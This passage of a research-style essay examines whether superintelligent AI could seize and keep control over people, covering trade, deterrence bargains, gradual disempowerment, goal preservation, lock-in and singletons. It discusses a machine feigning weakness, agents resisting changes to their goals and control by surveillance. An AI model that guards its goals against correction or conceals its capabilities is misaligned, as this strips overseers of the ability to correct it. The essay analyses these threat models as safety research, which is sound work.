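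Rivalry between machines wouldn't necessarily keep people in control. Two AI companies' agents might be three months apart and both decades ahead of any person. Agents can share long-run dominance, so for premise 5 the gap between machines and people matters more than the gap between the two leading machines. People's best hope of narrowing that gap may be to use AI themselves. Grace suggests that on large, important tasks, a person with powerful tools might do almost as well as an agent with the same abilities built in. In that case, people who controlled enough tools might withstand hostile agents for a long time, as long as the tools weren't agents themselves.

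### Trade and wages

Even if machines become better than people at everything, trade could benefit both sides. The economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage explains why. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or grow 10 meals, while a person can write one report or grow one meal. The machine gives up ten reports for each meal it grows, but the person gives up only one. If they exchange one meal for five reports, both do better than they would alone.

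The principle guarantees that people will have something to sell, but not that they will earn enough to live on. Nobody will pay a person more for a meal than a machine-grown one costs. Suppose a machine can grow ten meals an hour and a person can grow one. If machines are scarce and an hour of machine time costs $1,000, a machine-grown meal costs $100, so the person can earn up to $100 an hour. If machines become so plentiful that an hour costs $1, the person can earn at most 10 cents an hour. Thorstad mentions the possibility that human workers in such a market couldn't demand enough pay to live on.

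MIRI compares people to horses, which could still pull carts after the invention of the car but were no longer worth keeping. Unlike horses, people own land, companies and, for now, the machines. If their property rights survive, people could live very well on rent, dividends or taxes without wages. Some writers have proposed that AI companies bind themselves in advance to share extraordinary profits. As in the market models, this depends on the machines, or the people who control them, continuing to respect those rights.

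### Deterrence

MIRI's main objection to relying on trade is that a strong party may gain more by taking what it wants. Fighting has costs, however, and these give even a much stronger agent some reason to settle. Suppose a machine would win a war for all resources with probability p, and that the war would cost it a fraction c of those resources. War is then worth p − c to it, if its utility is proportional to what it gets. A settlement that leaves people a share s is worth 1 − s, so the machine prefers to settle as long as

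s < 1 − p + c.

If a superintelligent machine had a 60% chance of winning a war against people, and the war would destroy 10% of all resources, people could keep almost half of everything without giving the machine a reason to attack. If its chance of winning were 99% and the war would destroy 1%, they could keep only about 2%. That 2% might still make everyone rich if the economy had grown enormously, but the machine would hold the other 98%, so this sort of peace is a form of long-run dominance.

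The bargain is also unstable while the balance of power is shifting. If people expect the machine's chance of winning to rise from 30% to 90%, any share they agree on today may soon be more than they can defend. The machine can promise not to renegotiate, but people may not believe it. They then have a reason to shut it down while they can, and the machine has a reason to look weaker than it is. Trade and deterrence protect people best if machines gain strength slowly, or if both sides can commit to keep their promises even after their relative strength changes.

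### Losing control by delegation

All of this assumes that someone tries to take control. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without anyone seizing it, by handing over one task after another to AI. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people's participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can replace people in these roles, the institutions may keep running smoothly while having less and less reason to do what people want.

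Each step could look sensible. A bank might let an AI approve small loans because it makes fewer mistakes, then large loans, and eventually let it decide which kinds of business to support. A bank that refused would lose customers. The effects could also spread between institutions. If most of a government's revenue came from automated companies, it would have less reason to listen to voters and more reason to listen to the companies, which might then get laws that favoured further automation. The governments in Cade's 1966 prediction would have lost control in much the same way.

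This argument relies on people being unable or unwilling to reverse the process. It avoids the weakest part of Bostrom's argument because it doesn't require an intelligence explosion, a single winner or a hostile machine. Grace gives reasons to think the process might be slow. Employers may prefer people with tools to agents whose values they can't verify, and governments could subsidise human involvement. AI systems generally don't receive wages, so the profits from their work go to their owners. On the other hand, as Chan and colleagues point out, people who stop doing AI research may lose the expertise they would need to notice that something had gone wrong. The same could happen to loan officers, judges and generals.

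It isn't obvious who would be in control in the end. If the machines followed instructions, a small number of people might gain power. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the main functions of the state could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a would-be dictator needs. If the machines had no lasting goals of their own, perhaps nobody would be in control, and competition would determine how the economy developed. Gradual disempowerment leads to long-run dominance by superintelligent agents only if the systems people come to depend on also pursue their own goals and can refuse when people ask for control back.

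## Whether control, once gained, would last

A machine that can refuse to hand back control today may still lose it later to a rival or to its own copies, or give it up because it no longer wants it. Premise 6, that control will last, is a stronger claim the longer the period it covers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) note in *AGI and Lock-in* that life on Earth could survive for millions of years, and life in space plausibly for trillions.

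Over periods like these, small risks add up. An agent with a 1% chance of losing control in any century has about a 90% chance of keeping it for 1,000 years and a 37% chance of keeping it for 10,000, but practically no chance of keeping it for a million. For an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to reduce the risk to about one in 14,000 per century, which is far lower than any government has ever achieved.

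The risk could fall over time, however. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a world government that is secure for ten years uses that time to make itself secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. Seventeen of these doubling periods cover more than a million years. If the government had a 10% risk of losing power in every period, it would have about a 17% chance of surviving all 17. If the risk started at 10% and halved each period, the government would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

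### Why an agent would guard its goals

Long-run dominance requires control to last. An agent whose goals changed might give its control away, so defenders of premise 6 usually start by considering whether its goals would stay the same. Bostrom extends Omohundro's point about the chess robot to any agent with a goal about the future, since the agent is more likely to achieve the goal if it still has that goal later.

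For software agents, he considers this reason even more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops running, as long as another copy pursues the same goal. In Gallow's model, agents with random desires are also biased towards keeping those desires.

Bostrom allows four exceptions:

- An agent might adopt a new goal so that others will trust it. For example, it could make keeping its promises a final goal and let its partners inspect its code.
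- Others might care what its goals are, and it might want to please or frustrate them.
- It might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- It might delete part of a goal that costs more to store than it is worth. A machine with elaborate preferences about unicorns could save memory by forgetting them.

An agent with no rivals has few others to reassure or please, so it probably faces less pressure to change its goals than an agent that has to bargain with equals.

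### Whether it is irrational to drop a goal

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (choosing suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). The argument for instrumental convergence relies only on means-rationality. They claim an agent can drop a goal without ever failing to take the required means to a goal it has at the time.

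A critic illustrates their argument with a simplified example. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She paints all day without pressing the button and wakes up with no interest in the wall. She worked towards her goal on the first day and no longer had it on the second, so she never seems to have neglected a goal she had at the time.

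The critic replies that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew she had to keep that goal to get one. Southan and colleagues accept that it is normally irrational to deprive oneself of the means to a goal. They make an exception when the means is keeping the goal, because the failure then occurs only after the agent has stopped caring about it.

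The dispute is partly about how an agent evaluates its future. Suppose a machine makes ten paperclips a day and has ten days left. After the first day, it could switch to wanting cakes, and it can bake 20 a day. If it judges the whole future by its present goal, keeping the goal is worth 100 and switching is worth 10. If it judges each day by what it will want on that day, keeping the goal is worth 100 and switching is worth 190. By this second method, it would do even better to switch to wanting something that takes no effort. Southan, who has neither method in mind, claims only that an agent can no longer fail to achieve a goal once it has dropped that goal.

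The critic is probably right about agents that want the future to turn out a certain way. If Marian wants the wall to be blue, rather than just to succeed at whatever she is doing, she has a good reason to press the button. Southan concedes that preserving a goal is usually useful, and doesn't predict that machines will abandon their goals.

Even so, over a million years it matters whether keeping its goals is required of an agent or merely useful. An agent that is merely content to keep its goals will probably lose them at some point, while one that regards losing them as a disaster will take precautions. One commenter expects developers to build the second kind, because people are like this themselves, nobody has a good plan for building very useful AI that isn't, and current systems already seem somewhat protective of their values. Southan finds this plausible but points out that it relies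 on facts about the machines people are likely to build, whereas the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to cover even a completely alien mind.

### Storing a goal for a million years

An agent can refuse a change to its goals only if it foresees the change. The usual argument that agents will preserve their goals, as *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes it, assumes that an agent can predict which actions will alter its goals. The argument doesn't cover damage, or experiences whose effects the agent can't predict.

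Damage is the easier problem. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a 1% chance of corruption before the next check, independently of the others. If the machine keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the chance of a wrong result is about 0.03%. With 11 copies, it is about one in two billion. Finnveden and colleagues point out that real error-correcting codes achieve this with much less storage, and that a machine can protect its calculations similarly by running each step on several pieces of hardware. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the copies should be far apart. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

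A perfectly preserved text can still become hard to apply. We have the Bible, but we can't ask its authors about dilemmas created by modern technology. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a mind instead, such as an AI that has spent years discussing a constitution and its purpose with the people who wrote it. When a new kind of case came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of that AI and ask for its judgement. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could consult the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

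Goal drift is harder to prevent because it can happen even when everything works correctly. A machine that runs a world has to keep learning, and what it learns may change its goals, particularly if they are mixed up with its other habits of thought, as people's seem to be. A system whose goal is to protect persons might also have trouble once there are billions of partly merged digital minds, because its concept of a person would not clearly apply to them.

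Finnveden and colleagues propose several safeguards. The institution could frequently reset its systems to a state it had already tested. It could have systems that had learned little supervise those that had learned a lot, and put experienced systems through simulated crises that they couldn't distinguish from real ones. Before an important decision, it could brief several fresh copies, give each the arguments in a different order, and see whether they agreed. It could also avoid any idea that reliably caused trouble and, in the extreme case, halt philosophy and technological progress.

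They consider the case that information could be preserved solid, but are less sure that drift could be prevented, because they can't show that they have identified every source of it. They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, because it could stagnate. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a stable society could last a trillion years. These claims are about whether such stability is feasible, and are much weaker evidence about whether it is likely.

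They also assume AI of roughly human ability that shares its makers' goals, and they don't discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after machines had taken over. But a superintelligent agent ruling on its own behalf would face much the same problem, because it would need copies and successors that shared its goals. It would have difficulty testing a successor more intelligent than itself. It could build successors that were only slightly better and check each with many copies of the older system, or it could stop improving. It could move this slowly if it had no rivals, but perhaps not if it were in a race.

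### A world with one decision-maker

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one top decision-maker that can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a machine or a tyranny, but it could also be a democratic world republic or a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. Bostrom thinks life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and that it might stay stable forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop challengers from emerging.

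His definition of a singleton partly settles whether its control would last. A world order counts as a singleton only if it can prevent every threat to its supremacy, so we would expect singletons to last. But the definition doesn't show that anything could have that power.

To assess whether control would last, Finnveden and colleagues examine why past governments fell. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Leaders age and die, and their successors change course, whereas software doesn't age. This may make less difference than people expect. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which they cite, indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing. New technologies can also bring new groups to power, but a ruler that already controlled most of the economy could adopt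 any invention itself.

Rebellions often succeed because soldiers and police join them or stand aside. A machine could remove this danger by replacing its human supporters with machines that share its goals. It would then need only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space. MacAskill adds that a regime able to design its subjects might not need to watch them, because it could make people or AIs that sincerely approved of it.

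MacAskill argues that civilisation could settle even though history has never stopped changing before, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot. He is far from certain that this will happen soon. He expects the variance in how good the future might be to fall by about a third this century, which would leave much undecided.

### A world of rivals

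If several superintelligent agents instead share power and none can restrain the rest, competition may change what they want. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *On Evolved Values* that wherever selection is strong enough, our distant descendants, biological or artificial, will come to value having more descendants. Bostrom cites an earlier model of Hanson's in which rival colonists race through space and burn up the resources they find unless a singleton prevents it.

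In *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2005), Bostrom sees no firm reason to expect evolution to move in desirable directions. He also warns against taking comfort from the long success of life on Earth. Observers can exist only where intelligent life has evolved, so they would see a record of success even if life usually failed elsewhere.

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, is less worried that selection will eliminate most goals. According to *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, he argued in 2012 that agents who want to fill the universe with happy lives should expand nearly as readily as agents who only want to expand, because they can claim the stars first and create the happy lives later. Any agent with a sufficiently long-term goal could copy its most aggressive rival in this way.

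The speed-of-light limit strengthens this reply. Suppose it takes ten years to reach the next star and one year to build new probes there. If the happy civilisation takes 1% longer to build them because it stops to look after its inhabitants, it moves on every 11.01 years instead of every 11. The region it has reached at any time is then only about 0.3% smaller. Small sacrifices would matter far more if growth could stay exponential forever. An economy that grew by 2% a year would be about seven times as large after 10,000 years as one that grew by 1.98%.

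Selection would still eliminate some goals. Impatient agents would fall behind, as they do in markets, and so would agents unwilling to do something that expansion required. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* gives the example of an agent that objects to causing "space pollution". The strategy also fails if the race never ends. If attackers could always seize a star system that lowered its defences, there might never be a safe time to start creating the happy lives.

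Shulman's reply also depends on goals being stable. A civilisation that behaved exactly like its ruthless rival for a million years would still need its original purpose for the stars at the end. If its goals had drifted, it might keep expanding out of habit. So preserving goals matters even more in a competitive world, where agents have less time for the slow checks that Finnveden and colleagues recommend.

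The argument's conclusion can be true in a world of rivals even if no goal survives. Control of the Earth could pass through 10,000 superintelligent agents over a million years, each wanting something different from the last. None of them would rule for long, but superintelligent agents would be in control throughout, and people would never regain control. The conclusion would be false if selection replaced these agents with something simpler that copied itself without deciding anything, because then nobody would be in control.

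### Decay and factions

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that no single agent could hold power forever, because minds and states stay united only while they are working against outside resistance. A ruler of everything would have no outside enemy, so its parts would start competing for power. Intelligence agencies, armies, industries and cities have conflicting interests even when they share ultimate values. In the essay's example, a superintelligence's data centres in the eastern and western United States end up in an armed disagreement.

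Most of this evidence comes from people, who have private ambitions and can't be copied or reset. Two machines that both want as many paperclips as possible have no reason to care which of them makes the paperclips. Finnveden and colleagues accept that copies of a human brain might fight, since each would care about its own happiness, but they think new designs could avoid this. But shared goals wouldn't prevent every conflict. If one machine believed that the other's plan would destroy them both, it might attack to protect the goal they shared.

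Palladium also doubts that any fixed goal can last once its success has changed the world. Americans valued liberty in the eighteenth century, but liberty helped create a world in which the idea is much harder to apply. Finnveden and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which an institution aims to stay in power, obey its population and avoid interfering with people's opinions. If a new technology led the population to want a different government, the institution would have to give up one of these aims.

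Copies can also fail together. If one subtle argument could mislead every copy in the same way, adding copies wouldn't help. The institution could refuse to consider unfamiliar arguments, but that might leave it unprepared for unfamiliar dangers. For example, a civilisation that stopped developing technology too early could be trapped on Earth when the Sun expanded.

The essay's last objection cites Gödel's and Löb's theorems, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself, and MIRI's failure to find a design for an agent that would provably keep its goals. These results count against a mathematical guarantee of stability, but they don't rule out an extremely reliable agent. Finnveden and colleagues rely on testing and backups instead of proof. However, a test lasting a century can't directly reveal a fault that takes 100,000 years to appear.

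### Distance and surprise

Space settlement would make it easier for a goal to survive somewhere but harder for one agency to control everything. A colony 1,000 light years away would wait at least 2,000 years for the answer to a question. Bostrom notes that a government of Earth wouldn't be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

Each colony could carry its own copy of the original goal, but more colonies mean more chances for one to drift from it. If there were a million colonies, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of drifting in any thousand years, we would expect about one to drift every thousand years. If star systems are easy to conquer, an aggressive deviant could spread. MacAskill thinks they may be much easier to defend than to capture, in which case a deviant would keep its own system but gain no others.

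Whoever settled the stars first could hold them indefinitely, even without a singleton. MacAskill says settlement could happen surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion, since sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy would probably take only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours. Long-run dominance by many separate agents may therefore need less coordination than dominance by one.

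Unexpected events could still end even the strongest ruler's control. Finnveden and colleagues think alien civilisations are the most likely cause, because they might already be more powerful when we met them. They also point out that people have studied the universe scientifically for only a few hundred years, so we can't be very sure how it will behave over the next trillion years. MacAskill expects fewer upheavals once civilisation has discovered every major technology, but a ruler might have trouble knowing when that had happened.

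Most of these dangers threaten a particular ruler or goal more than they threaten rule by machines. Palladium predicts that without a singleton, there would be an ecosystem of beings far more capable than humans, living by the law of the jungle, in a future that may be incompatible with natural humanity. If a singleton's copies fought a civil war, one of them would most likely win. People might regain some control if a faction needed their help, or if an agent that wanted to give control back came to power. Otherwise, they would need a disaster that disabled the machines everywhere but left people alive.
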